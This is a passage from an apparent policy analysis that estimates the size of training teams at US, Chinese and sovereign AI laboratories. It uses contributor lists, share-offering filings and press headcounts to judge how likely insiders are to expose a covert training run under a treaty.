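DeepSeek's V4, also from 2026, appears in that bibliography under the company's name alone, whereas V3 and V3.2 are listed with every author. This is weak evidence that the V4 report names nobody or that DeepSeek changed its policy, because OpenAI asked readers to cite the GPT-4 report as "OpenAI (2023)" even though that report has the most detailed list of all.

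There are so few lists of contributors that the evidence gets worse when even one large laboratory stops publishing its own. The only list that shows how many people worked on pre-training is OpenAI's from March 2023, which names 68. It predates AI systems writing much of the code at frontier laboratories. A similar run today may need fewer people because tools are better, or more because clusters are larger and the data is more complicated. The later lists in the table don't show which is true, because none of them separates out pre-training.

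The companies that still publish names are also not a random sample, since the most secretive laboratories have the most reason to sign their papers as a team. If those laboratories also organise their work differently, perhaps with smaller groups and tighter limits on who knows what, the published counts will be least accurate for the projects that a secret one would most resemble.

A missing list of names doesn't indicate the size of a team. Nor was Microsoft hiding a run when it left one out, since it announced the model and described the cluster. But because some lists are missing, an inspector could not rely on published credits even for declared runs. Laboratories would have to supply the names privately, ideally sorted by task, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and with the dates each person worked, which no published list in the table includes.

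## How much of a laboratory works on a single run?

Most people at a large American AI laboratory do not work on training its next model. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so a core team of 40 to 275 people would be about 1 to 5 per cent of its staff. The total headcount is fairly reliable, but the size of the core team is much less certain. Laboratories keep the structure of their training teams secret, so the range comes from older or smaller projects.

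### Current headcounts

Anthropic's headcount is the best documented because the company is selling shares to the public, and US law requires it to describe its business to investors first. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, on 26 October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on that filing, reports that the workforce grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the same figures.

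The only figures for OpenAI come from a press report. In March 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, put OpenAI's staff at 4,500 and reported a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. According to Mint's summary of the story, most of the new hires would go into product development, engineering, research and sales, and OpenAI also wanted more people to help businesses use its tools. So at least some of the planned hiring has little to do with training models.

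Google DeepMind has about 4,000 employees, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint republished in 2026. That figure excludes people elsewhere in Google who work on its models, possibly many. If everyone on the Gemini 2.5 list worked at DeepMind, the list would cover 82 per cent of the laboratory's employees, including non-technical staff.

It is harder to give a number for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or for Meta's AI division. The same column includes xAI in a combined estimate for four laboratories but gives no separate figure, and it leaves Meta out. Meta's company-wide headcount would not be a good substitute because it mostly counts people who work on social networks and advertising.

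| Laboratory | Staff | Date | Basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | share-offering filing | outside contractors |
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | March 2026 | two unnamed people, via the Financial Times | everyone hired since |
| Google DeepMind | about 4,000 | 2026 | newspaper column | other Google staff who work on Gemini |
| xAI | no separate figure | 2026 | part of a four-laboratory estimate | not known |

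The dates matter because these companies grow so quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI had 4,500 employees and Anthropic would have had only about 3,200, assuming steady growth. Anthropic's larger figure in the table is from a later date.

### Checking Anthropic's figure

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough check on its headcount. According to Barron's figures from the filing, republished by Mint, the company had $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the twelve months to September. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an inaccurate headcount of 5,000, because the first leaves out revenue from October to December 2025.

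Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025. EconoTimes gives revenue for the first half of both years. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue for the third quarter of both years, taken from the amendment Anthropic filed on 2 November.

| Step | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|
| January to June 2026 | 16,286 |
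| July to September 2026 | 16,956 |
| Nine months of 2026 | 33,242 |
| October to December 2025 (4,590 − 1,163 − 1,382) | 2,045 |
| Twelve months to 30 September 2026 | 35,287 |

Dividing $35,287 million by $6.6 million per employee gives 5,347 employees. This is an upper limit, because IBTimes UK describes the ratio as "above" $6.6 million. A ratio of $6.7 million would give 5,267 employees, and the reported figure of 5,300 lies between the two.

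This rules out a misprint, but it isn't independent evidence, because Anthropic calculated the ratio from its own headcount. It also shows that Anthropic divided by its staff at the end of the period. Dividing by the average of the headcounts on the first and last days of the year would have given about $9.7 million, because the company had far fewer people a year earlier.

The same method gives the earlier headcount. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, which makes the 2024 quarter's revenue about $197 million. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2025 was then about $2,742 million. At the $1.4 million per employee that EconoTimes reports for that period, Anthropic had about 1,960 people. IBTimes UK puts headcount growth over the following year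 at about 170 per cent, which also gives 1,960.

### How many of them are technical?

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that technical employees fell from 61 to 56 per cent of the company's workforce in a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Anthropic published the study, which examines how AI is changing the company's hiring and work, and two of the four authors are Anthropic economists. They had access to employment records that no outsider has.

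Those shares of the headcounts above come to about 1,200 technical employees in September 2025 and about 2,970 a year later. The study's twelve months may not match the filing's, and an error of one percentage point would change the later figure by 53 people. Still, the number of technical employees clearly rose sharply while their share fell, as NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* also points out. The other staff, in jobs such as sales, finance and recruitment, roughly tripled from about 770 to 2,330.

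"Technical" staff presumably include people who build the Claude app, run the billing system or protect the company's network, as well as those who train models. Job titles don't help much in telling them apart. In *Join the team*, Anthropic tells applicants that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. The 2,970 figure is therefore an upper limit on how many Anthropic employees could do technical work on a run, and is probably well above the actual number.

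### Counting staff from the outside

Most laboratories haven't filed to sell shares, so outsiders usually estimate their headcount from employees' public profiles. Software collects the profiles that list the laboratory as the current employer, removes duplicates and sorts people by job title or location. The estimate misses people without a profile and new employees who haven't updated theirs, and it wrongly includes people who have left but still list the old job. Estimators can adjust the total to correct for these errors, but they have to guess by how much.

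Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, made such an estimate for the Bloomberg columnist after the laboratories declined to provide numbers. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. The column puts the combined staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at more than 11,000. Glass.ai identified 373 of them, or about 3 per cent, as working full time on safety.

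The total of "more than 11,000" looks low. OpenAI's 4,500 and DeepMind's 4,000 leave 2,500 for Anthropic and xAI. At a steady rate of growth, Anthropic alone would have passed 2,500 around the end of 2025, and the column came out after that, since it mentions a resignation in February 2026. Adding about 3,200 for Anthropic in March brings the total to about 11,700 without xAI, so the published figure is still true but works better as a minimum than as an estimate.

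Mint reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected to the safety estimates rather than the total. All three called the estimates too low and again declined to supply their own, while xAI didn't answer. Anthropic argued that it spreads safety work across all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people "materially understates" how many employees spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI.

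Anthropic has an interest in a higher number, but its objection is reasonable. Glass.ai tried to count generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Its count could therefore be too high in some places and still miss full-time staff in others. Counting the people on one training run would be even harder, because an engineer may advertise an interest in safety on a public profile but has good reason not to name an unreleased model there.

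Anthropic's filing can be used to check another estimate of this kind. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts 3,501 of Anthropic's people in North America in 2026, or 74.4 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 4,700. That is 11 per cent below the filing's number for 30 September. Anthropic was adding hundreds of people a month, so if Revelio made its estimate a few months earlier, the true error could be smaller, or the estimate could even have been too high.

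The regional breakdown is less convincing. Revelio places 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, more than the 109 it places in Western Europe, and another 85 in the Arab states and North Africa. Some of these may be contractors, or people who overstate a loose connection with a famous company. A total can still be about right if errors like these offset the people the search missed.

The research institute Epoch AI also keeps a database of AI companies, which You and Somala documented. It covers staff, revenue, funding and compute for many of the main developers, so a reader can compare a company's size with its computing power. But a company's total headcount doesn't show how its employees divide their time between models.

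### What happened at OpenAI as it grew

OpenAI's early contributor lists let us compare the number of people on a run with the size of the company's staff. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* gives OpenAI's headcount as 375 in February and 770 later the same year. The year is almost certainly 2023, since the same passage says Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and Anthropic had reached 940 by the end of 2024.

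OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after it had 375 employees.

| Group on the GPT-4 list | People | Compared with 375 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone named | about 280 | 75% |
| Training of any kind | 137 | 37% |
| Pre-training | 68 | 18% |
| Core contributors to pre-training | 18 | 5% |

These percentages are approximate, because much of the work took place earlier, when OpenAI was presumably smaller, and some of the people named may have left by February. Even so, GPT-4 must have involved most of the company, and more than a third of the staff helped train it.

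The later lists suggest that the share of OpenAI's staff who train a single model has fallen. If it had stayed the same, about 1,640 of the company's 4,500 employees would have worked on training one in March 2026. OpenAI named 417 people for GPT-4o and about 235 for o1, both released in 2024, when it presumably had at least the 770 employees it had reached in 2023. The lists therefore equal at most 54 and 31 per cent of the staff, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-4. The o1 page has gaps, but even GPT-4o's long list equals a smaller share of the staff than GPT-4's.

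### Why core teams stay small

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute, recommends keeping the core modelling team small as the company around it grows. This is the first recommendation in his Interconnects article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, and he draws it from the teams that regularly release leading models. The article is based on his own projects and off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, so readers can't check most of it.

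Part of the reason is that someone has to fit all the improvements into one model. A laboratory does only a few large pre-training runs a year. Many groups may have ideas for better data or a better design, but a few people have to choose which go into the next run. Lambert thinks it "seems impossible" to scale up that job. Two hundred people can't usefully settle the final mix of training data. But he thinks it is very easy to add people who acquire data or write evaluations, because they can work without constant contact with everyone else. Many product decisions also don't depend on the details of training.

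Lambert also blames office politics. In a large organisation, teams defend their territory and push to get their own work into the final model, whether or not it helps. Senior managers may order a team to follow a technical idea that the experiments don't support. The people training the model are the first to learn what works, and Lambert argues that this information has to reach management quickly, which is easier when a team is small enough to sit in one room and talk.

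Larger laboratories divide the work, but he advises them to do so only where the parts don't have to be designed together. For example, one team can work on post-training methods while another shapes the model's character. Some of the larger companies keep a separate team for reasoning. He thinks research that may take years to pay off should also be separate, because a modelling team thinks about the next model or perhaps the one after it.

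Anthropic describes itself differently, telling applicants in a job advert that its staff work "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". An advert is a poor source on how a company of 5,300 people works, but the two accounts can both be true, because hundreds of researchers may contribute to the same model while a much smaller group puts it together.

Lambert gives no number for a frontier laboratory. His only worked example is Tülu 3, a post-training project at the Allen Institute that started from Meta's finished Llama 3.1 models. It had more than 20 authors and was the main focus of the institute's post-training team from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The team used between 100 and 600 GPUs at a time and evaluated about 1,000 models, including intermediate versions and competitors' models. Most of the team's hours probably went on preparing data, since Lambert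 notes that watching the GPUs is largely idle work.

He thinks two to four engineers could apply the same approach now that it has been worked out. In general, he estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources needed to repeat well-documented work, which fits Hugging Face's view of pre-training. A government that only wanted to match a published model in secret could therefore do it with a much smaller team than one that wanted to overtake the leading laboratories.

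The Bloomberg column gives an even smaller example from Google DeepMind, where a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of the work on protein folding that won a share of a Nobel Prize. The columnist compares this with a workforce of about 4,000, which would make the team 0.3 per cent of the laboratory. But predicting the shapes of proteins is a narrower task than building a general language model, so a dozen is too low an estimate for a frontier run.

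### A range for the core team

The low estimate of about 40 people adds the 18 core contributors OpenAI named for GPT-4's pre-training to the little over 20 people who worked on Tülu 3's post-training. It assumes that the two groups wouldn't overlap, that everyone in them worked mainly on the one model for months, and that Lambert is right that core teams don't grow with the company. It also assumes that a frontier laboratory today needs no more people for post-training than a research institute did in 2024, though it probably needs more.

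The middle estimate counts all 137 people who had some part in training GPT-4 as core. This is too many for GPT-4 itself, since some of them surely helped for only a few weeks, but it leaves room for work that has grown since, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. The high estimate is 274, double the middle one, which is a guess to allow for larger clusters and more complicated data. By comparison, GPT-4o's list was about 50 per cent longer than GPT-4's.

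| Assumed core team | Share of Anthropic's technical staff (about 2,970) | Share of all Anthropic staff (5,300) | Share of all OpenAI staff (4,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 137 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 274 | 9.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

The Anthropic columns use the company's September 2026 headcount and assume that the technical share was still 56 per cent. OpenAI's column uses the March figure, so its percentages are probably too high now. None of the three team sizes comes from inside Anthropic, and its core team could fall outside the range, particularly because Claude now writes most of the company's code.

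The number of people who work on almost nothing else seems more likely to fall in the lower half of the range. A figure in the upper half would require counting every contributor to GPT-4's training as full time and assuming a core team several times the size of Tülu 3's.

These shares are for one run, and a laboratory may have several under way. Anthropic sells Claude in four tiers, from Haiku to Fable. If it trained two models at once with separate teams, the share of its staff in a core team would double, but the number who knew each run well would stay the same. In practice, some people probably work on both.

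Counting everyone who contributes a part gives a larger share. Most published contributor lists name 190 to 420 people, which would be 4 to 8 per cent of Anthropic's staff. A recruiter who joined Anthropic in 2026 may know no more about its next model than a newspaper reader does, and people like her account for part of the company's growth from 940 to 5,300 staff.

Company headcount is therefore a poor way to estimate the chance of a leak under an agreement that relies on insiders. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, the chance of exposure is 33 per cent with a core team of 40, 75 per cent with 137 people and 94 per cent with 274. With 5,300 people, exposure would be nearly certain, but a state wouldn't need most of them and would have no reason to tell them.

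## How large are the teams at Chinese laboratories?

The leading Chinese laboratories employ far fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees in 2025. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had a little over 300 in July 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen team had about 100 in March. Together, the three have roughly a ninth as many people as Anthropic. But the contributor lists from DeepSeek and Moonshot are about as long as OpenAI's, so the gap may come more from sales, legal and product staff than from the people who train models.

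### DeepSeek's staff and its lists

DeepSeek doesn't disclose its headcount. Press reports, repeated in June 2026 by Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación*, put it at fewer than 200. That fits the DeepSeek-V3 contributor list of 197 people, ten of whom had already left. If the figure is right, nearly everyone at the company was on that list, including the annotators and the business staff. But a journalist could have got the figure by counting the names, in which case the match isn't evidence that it's right.

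By December 2025 the list for V3.2 had 263 names, more than the reported staff. Either DeepSeek had grown or the list included people who weren't employees, such as interns and former staff. In June 2026 the company announced that it wanted to at least double the size of every department, and it advertised jobs including data engineer and development engineer.

DeepSeek has also continued to name its contributors. The V4 report evidently lists them, because the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, used its author list in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (June 2026). The update covers 356 different authors across seven reports, compared with 223 across the first five. The total rose 60 per cent in about a year, even though the researchers applied a stricter rule for inclusion.

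DeepSeek's research and engineering group had 107 people on the V2 list in May 2024 and apparently 212, about twice as many, on the V3.2 list nineteen months later. A much smaller group leads the work on particular models. DeepSeek named four core contributors to DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model for writing software, and all four were among the 18 core contributors to the reasoning model R1 seven months later.

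### How the Hoover study traced DeepSeek's people

The update extends Zegart and Johnston's study, the most detailed public account of the people at any frontier laboratory. Zegart and Johnston looked up each author named in DeepSeek's first five reports in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. An OpenAlex profile lists the papers attributed to one person and the institution printed on each paper. The researchers used these profiles to build a dated career history for each author. Someone whose papers gave a Beijing address one year and a Californian address the next would count as having moved from China to the United States.

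They found profiles for 211 of the 223 authors, and institutional affiliations for 201. They also counted how many of the five reports listed each person as an author.

| Reports signed | People |
|---|---|
| All five | 31 |
| Four | 50 |
| Three | 64 |
| Two | 55 |
| One | 22 |

(The table adds up to 222, one short of the total in the text of the study.)

Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who signed every paper the Key Team. The team includes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. All of its members worked in research and engineering, and one also worked in data annotation.

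Most of DeepSeek's authors trained in China. Of the 201 whose institutions are known, 111 (55 per cent) had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions, and all but four had some Chinese affiliation. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with more than a hundred institutes, accounts for 53 authors, followed by Peking University with 21 and Tsinghua University with 16. About a quarter of the authors had at some point been affiliated with an American institution, most of them for one year.

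Members of the Key Team had more international experience. Of the 28 for whom the study has institutional affiliations, half had spent part of their careers abroad, including eight in the United States.

In the 2026 update, 31 people appear on all seven reports. They must be the same 31 who appeared on all of the first five, because anyone on all seven was also on those. Nobody in the group dropped off the lists between January 2024 and April 2026. They may not all still work at DeepSeek, though, because the company has listed former staff before.

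### What the study can miss

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had only 39 authors, so the Key Team, which includes only people who signed all five reports, could have no more than 39 members, however many people were central to the company. It excludes, for example, an engineer who kept the cluster running for every general model but never worked on the coding one.

Excluding the coding report would raise the number of people who signed every report in the study from 31 to between 73 and 81. Thirty-one of the 39 coding authors signed everything, so at most eight of the 50 people who signed four reports can have worked on the coding model. The other 42 or more missed only that report.

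Seventy-three is a better estimate of DeepSeek's long-standing technical staff than 31. At least 85 per cent of the 86 people named on the company's first report were still on its lists a year later. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, as assumed earlier, a secret known to 31 people has a 27 per cent chance of coming out, and one known to 73 has a 52 per cent chance. Neither number strictly measures the core team, because being named on a report doesn't show how much of the year someone spent on the model.

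The career histories are less reliable than the counts. OpenAlex has to match papers to people, and many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in the Latin alphabet. The study includes authors listed only as "B. Zhang" and "Y. Q. Wang". It also places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the American arm of the drug company Otsuka in 2025. A few AI researchers do work in hospitals, but OpenAlex has more likely merged different people. Liang is listed among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, which seems unlikely because he was running a hedge fund in China.

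Confusing a researcher with a namesake usually adds institutions to the researcher's record. The share of DeepSeek's staff with American experience is therefore probably lower than the study's 24 per cent, and the share who never left China is probably higher. One-year stays are particularly doubtful, because a single paper by a namesake could create one.

Zegart and Johnston use citation counts to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had suggested, but merged profiles inflate these counts too. The median author had 249 citations in the first study and 681 in the update. Much of that rise may not reflect experience, since a new graduate who co-authored the R1 report could collect thousands of citations from it alone. The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, whereas the 2025 study gives 501.

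The records also differ on where the Key Team worked. In the first study, 14 members had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and in the update only ten had. Four members may have gained a foreign affiliation between the two studies, but it is at least as likely that OpenAlex changed which papers it assigns to them.

Missing records are a growing problem. The first study had no institution for 22 of its 223 authors (10 per cent), and the update has none for 85 of 356 (24 per cent). Zegart and Johnston thought the ten people whose profiles listed no institution were probably junior, since they had published very little. The update reports that 145 authors, or 53.5 per cent of those with records, have worked only at Chinese institutions. The share of the whole group would be 65 per cent if all 85 people without records had also worked only at Chinese institutions, and 41 per cent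 if none of them had.

### Who controls DeepSeek's computing power?

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, which uses mathematical models to trade. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a Chinese article about the company, describes it as the only firm outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip for AI work. With High-Flyer's backing, DeepSeek didn't have to raise money from outside investors in its early years.

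DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang kept control of the company. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026), most investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, where they have no votes and cannot withdraw for five years. Only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and can vote. Liang also put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money.

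He therefore almost certainly decides how much computing power the company buys, and some of the other long-standing staff presumably divide it between experiments.

### Moonshot

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. The technical report ends with a list of contributors. The Chinese technology site Leiphone counted 401 names on it in *谁在训练 Kimi K3 ?* ("Who is training Kimi K3?"). Citing public information, the article also puts Moonshot's staff at "300-odd".

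The two figures can't describe the same group of people. Moonshot may have credited interns, former staff or outside partners, or the staff figure may be out of date. More than 100 people joined through employee referrals alone in the past year, so a headcount from a few months earlier could be far too low. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, perhaps before the end of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). A share-offering document could settle the question, as Anthropic's filing did for its own staff.

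The K3 list doesn't give each person's tasks, so it doesn't show who worked on training. At least some of the people who worked on K3 seem to have specialised in serving the model to users. The head of Moonshot's inference systems, for example, is best known for Mooncake, software that lets the company answer 75 per cent more requests with the same hardware. A secret run would need few such specialists unless the government also planned to offer the model to many users.

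Moonshot has specialist teams but very little hierarchy. One co-founder leads the algorithm team, another is chief technology officer, and a vice-president designs the systems for training and serving models. The five founders each deal directly with 40 to 50 people, or 200 to 250 in total, which is most of the company. Moonshot has no job grades or performance targets, and 雷峰网 reports that it has no barriers between departments.

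The article is admiring, and start-ups like to describe themselves this way. If the description is accurate, though, an ordinary Moonshot employee could learn a good deal about a training run outside her own job. To keep a run secret, its organisers would first have to restrict employees' access to information, which the founders chose not to do.

Yang Zhilin, one of the founders, appears to make the big decisions. At a meeting in early 2025 an employee proposed a radical change of direction, and Yang went further by abandoning the K1 model and moving on to K2. That suggests he also makes the final decision on which model gets the largest share of the chips. The vice-president in charge of infrastructure must know how much computing power is available, even if he doesn't choose how to use it.

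### Qwen

Qwen is part of Alibaba, a much larger company, so the size of its team depends on who is counted. LeMagIT's *Alibaba change de stratégie IA et perd les têtes pensantes de Qwen*, a French report from March 2026, puts the team at about a hundred people and says that Alibaba no longer considered this enough. For comparison, the report says Google used nearly 1,000 people to train the first Gemini.

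The comparison understates the size of the Qwen team. Google's list for the first Gemini includes staff who worked on the app and on operations. At Alibaba, separate teams handled image generation and speech, and the cloud division owns the data centres. If Alibaba had counted everyone who contributed to the model, as Google apparently did, the total would have been well above a hundred.

The Qwen team had handled pre-training, post-training and image understanding together. In early 2026 Alibaba planned to split it along those lines and merge the parts with the groups that made its image and speech models. Qwen's technical leader, Lin Junyang, resigned on 3 March with several senior colleagues. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* reports that chief executive Eddie Wu then set up a foundation-model task force, which he would lead with two senior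 technology executives.

*周靖人走下主舞台* ("Zhou Jingren steps off the main stage"; 正见TrueView, 2026) describes three more reorganisations in about three months. In March, Alibaba created a new business group. In April, it created a company-wide technology committee and upgraded the model unit to a full division. In June, it moved that division into a unit called Token Foundry, directly under Wu. Zhou Jingren, who had taken over Qwen after Lin left, became chief scientist and then set up a research institute.

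In September Alibaba put Liu Dayiheng in charge of Qwen. He was already one of its senior researchers, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Zhou Hao, who joined from Google DeepMind, heads post-training. When an online publisher claimed in November that Zhou had left, the Qwen team denied it and threatened to sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

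If Alibaba did organise the work by stage, fewer of its staff would see a whole run. In the old team, someone who prepared the text for pre-training worked in the same group of a hundred as the people who later tested the finished model. Under the new arrangement, that person might prepare data for several models and follow none of them to the end. Alibaba wanted to develop and sell models faster, and there is no sign that it reorganised for secrecy. Still, an ordinary reorganisation can have much the same effect as deliberate compartmentalisation.

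The Qwen team struggled to get enough computing power, even though its parent company, Alibaba, runs one of the largest cloud businesses in China. Wu blamed poor communication, while Zhou Jingren spoke of a shortage that he was trying to fix. People above the Qwen team evidently made the decisions about computing power. Since June, the division that trains the models has reported directly to Wu.

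### Do Chinese laboratories do more with fewer people?

The claim that Chinese laboratories achieve more with fewer resources became widespread in early 2025, after DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that V3 had cost under $6 million to train. On staffing, comparing companies gives a very different result from comparing contributor lists.

| Company or model | People | What the figure counts | Date |
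|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | fewer than 200 | staff, from press reports | 2025 |
| Moonshot | 300-odd | staff, from a press report | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | staff, from a press report | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | staff, from a filing | September 2026 |
| o1 | about 235 | named contributors | 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 417 | named contributors | 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 263 | named contributors | December 2025 |
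| Kimi K3 | 401 | named contributors | July 2026 |

OpenAI has roughly 11 to 15 times as many employees as Moonshot, but its GPT-4o list is only 4 per cent longer than Moonshot's for Kimi K3. DeepSeek named more people for V3.2 than OpenAI did for o1. These lists have all the faults described earlier, and OpenAI's are from 2024, so its more recent models may have involved many more people. Even so, the lists are no evidence that a Chinese laboratory can train a model with a tenth of the people.

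The large difference in headcount mostly reflects the rest of the business. Anthropic had about 2,330 employees in non-technical jobs in September 2026, several times Moonshot's entire staff. They help Anthropic earn more revenue per employee than Moonshot does. By NDTV Profit's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by mid-2026, or at least $12 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Moonshot's passed $1 billion in August, or roughly $3 million for each of its 300 or so employees.

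Team sizes also leave out some workers employed by parent companies. Qwen's hundred people could train models because Alibaba Cloud's staff built and maintained the data centres. High-Flyer, a hedge fund, had bought thousands of chips for DeepSeek and may have employed some of the people who installed and maintained them. This doesn't explain Moonshot's small team, because Moonshot has no such parent. Outside China, OpenAI also relied on another company's workers, since Microsoft's Azure staff ran the machines on which it trained GPT-4 and o1.

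A laboratory also needs fewer researchers if others have already published solutions to the hard problems. Kimi K3 uses multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. DeepSeek introduced the method in its V2 report in May 2024, so Moonshot could use it without repeating the experiments behind it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, which suggests that the reduction in resources can be large.

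The same example is also the best argument for the small-team claim. DeepSeek invented the technique that Moonshot borrowed, and did so with 107 people in research and engineering. Since DeepSeek develops methods that other laboratories use, copying can't fully explain how it works with so small a team.

Some of the help may have been less legitimate. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic accused Moonshot in 2026 of secretly sending its users' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as its own and probably training on them. Moonshot had not responded publicly when the report was published. If the accusation is true, Moonshot got training examples that it would otherwise have had to pay people or run its own models to produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that V4 shows how much Chinese developers still benefit from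 American technology. It puts the American lead at seven months, which is long enough for a follower to learn from much of what the leader has done.

Smaller training runs are a weaker explanation. DeepSeek is short of chips, and V3 took less than half as much compute as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, but a smaller run wouldn't by itself remove the need for hundreds of researchers. In testimony to the US House science committee in 2025, Fist judged that V3 was impressively efficient but not far from the general trend in costs. The widely reported figure for V3's cost also left out earlier experiments. Zegart and Johnston report that experts put the true cost of the computing power closer to half a billion dollars.

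The laboratories don't seem to think their small size is an advantage worth keeping. DeepSeek wants to double its staff, Alibaba decided that a hundred people were too few for Qwen, and Moonshot has been hiring quickly. Some of the new staff will work for customers rather than on training. Moonshot, for example, recently assembled engineers to help large companies use its models. But DeepSeek's research and engineering group had already doubled before the company announced its latest expansion.

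DeepSeek is probably a better guide than Anthropic or OpenAI to how many people a government would need for a covert training run, because it trained a leading model with about 150 researchers and engineers and a very small commercial staff. The government would also need people to do the work of High-Flyer or Alibaba Cloud, and they would know at least that many chips were in use.

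## How large are the teams behind government and sovereign models?

A sovereign model is one that a government trains or pays for so that the country controls its own model. These programmes resemble a covert state training run more closely than OpenAI does, because a public body backs them and they have little commercial business. Two recent programmes published detailed contributor lists, which name 102 people for Switzerland's Apertus and 52 for South Korea's Solar Open 2. Both training runs exceeded the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but neither model was near the frontier of its time.

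### Apertus

Apertus is a family of open models that Swiss public universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released with outside partners in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors by task, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so readers can identify who did the pre-training. The table counts each person once, though some appear under several tasks.

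| Group | Apertus (2025) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, including its data and the cluster | 49 | 68 |
| Training of any kind | 81 | 137 |
| Everyone named | 102 | about 280 |

Of the 49 people, 12 are listed under pre-training, another 21 worked only on its data, and 16 are listed under infrastructure. Of the 21 people who had no part in training, eight only evaluated the model, ten only advised and three led the project. About four-fifths of the people on the Apertus list worked on training, compared with half of those on GPT-4's. The Swiss team had no paid product to launch, which probably explains most of the difference.

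The larger of the two Apertus models has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs and estimates that training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and nearly as much as was used for MAI-Thinking-1, so a publicly funded team of about a hundred can carry out a training run of that size.

Apertus was less impressive than its compute might suggest. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim that it approaches the best results among fully open models on multilingual tests, and they compare it mainly with models of similar size. Their aims also differed from those of a frontier laboratory. They left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, and about 40 per cent of their training data was in languages other than English.

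Fifteen of the 16 people under infrastructure work at CSCS. They had a lot to do because the CSCS supercomputer, Alps, serves many kinds of research and had never run such a large job. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe mismatched network software, a fault in the GPU driver and a Linux bug that crashed whole machines. The engineers fixed several of these problems with help from industry partners, whose staff must also have learned something about the job.

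### South Korea's project

The company Upstage is taking part in South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, which the Ministry of Science and ICT runs. Upstage released Solar Open 1 in January 2026 and Solar Open 2 in July. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 39 core contributors and 13 others. All but one of the core contributors work at Upstage. Eleven of the 13 others are academics at universities including Stanford and KAIST, so about 40 of the 52 are company staff.

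Upstage's list, like others, undercounts the team because it includes no one from Lablup, the company that built and ran the GPU clusters. Upstage thanks Lablup separately, along with Flitto, which assembled training data, and Nota, which compressed the model to make it cheaper to run. By contrast, the Swiss team named the people who ran its machines.

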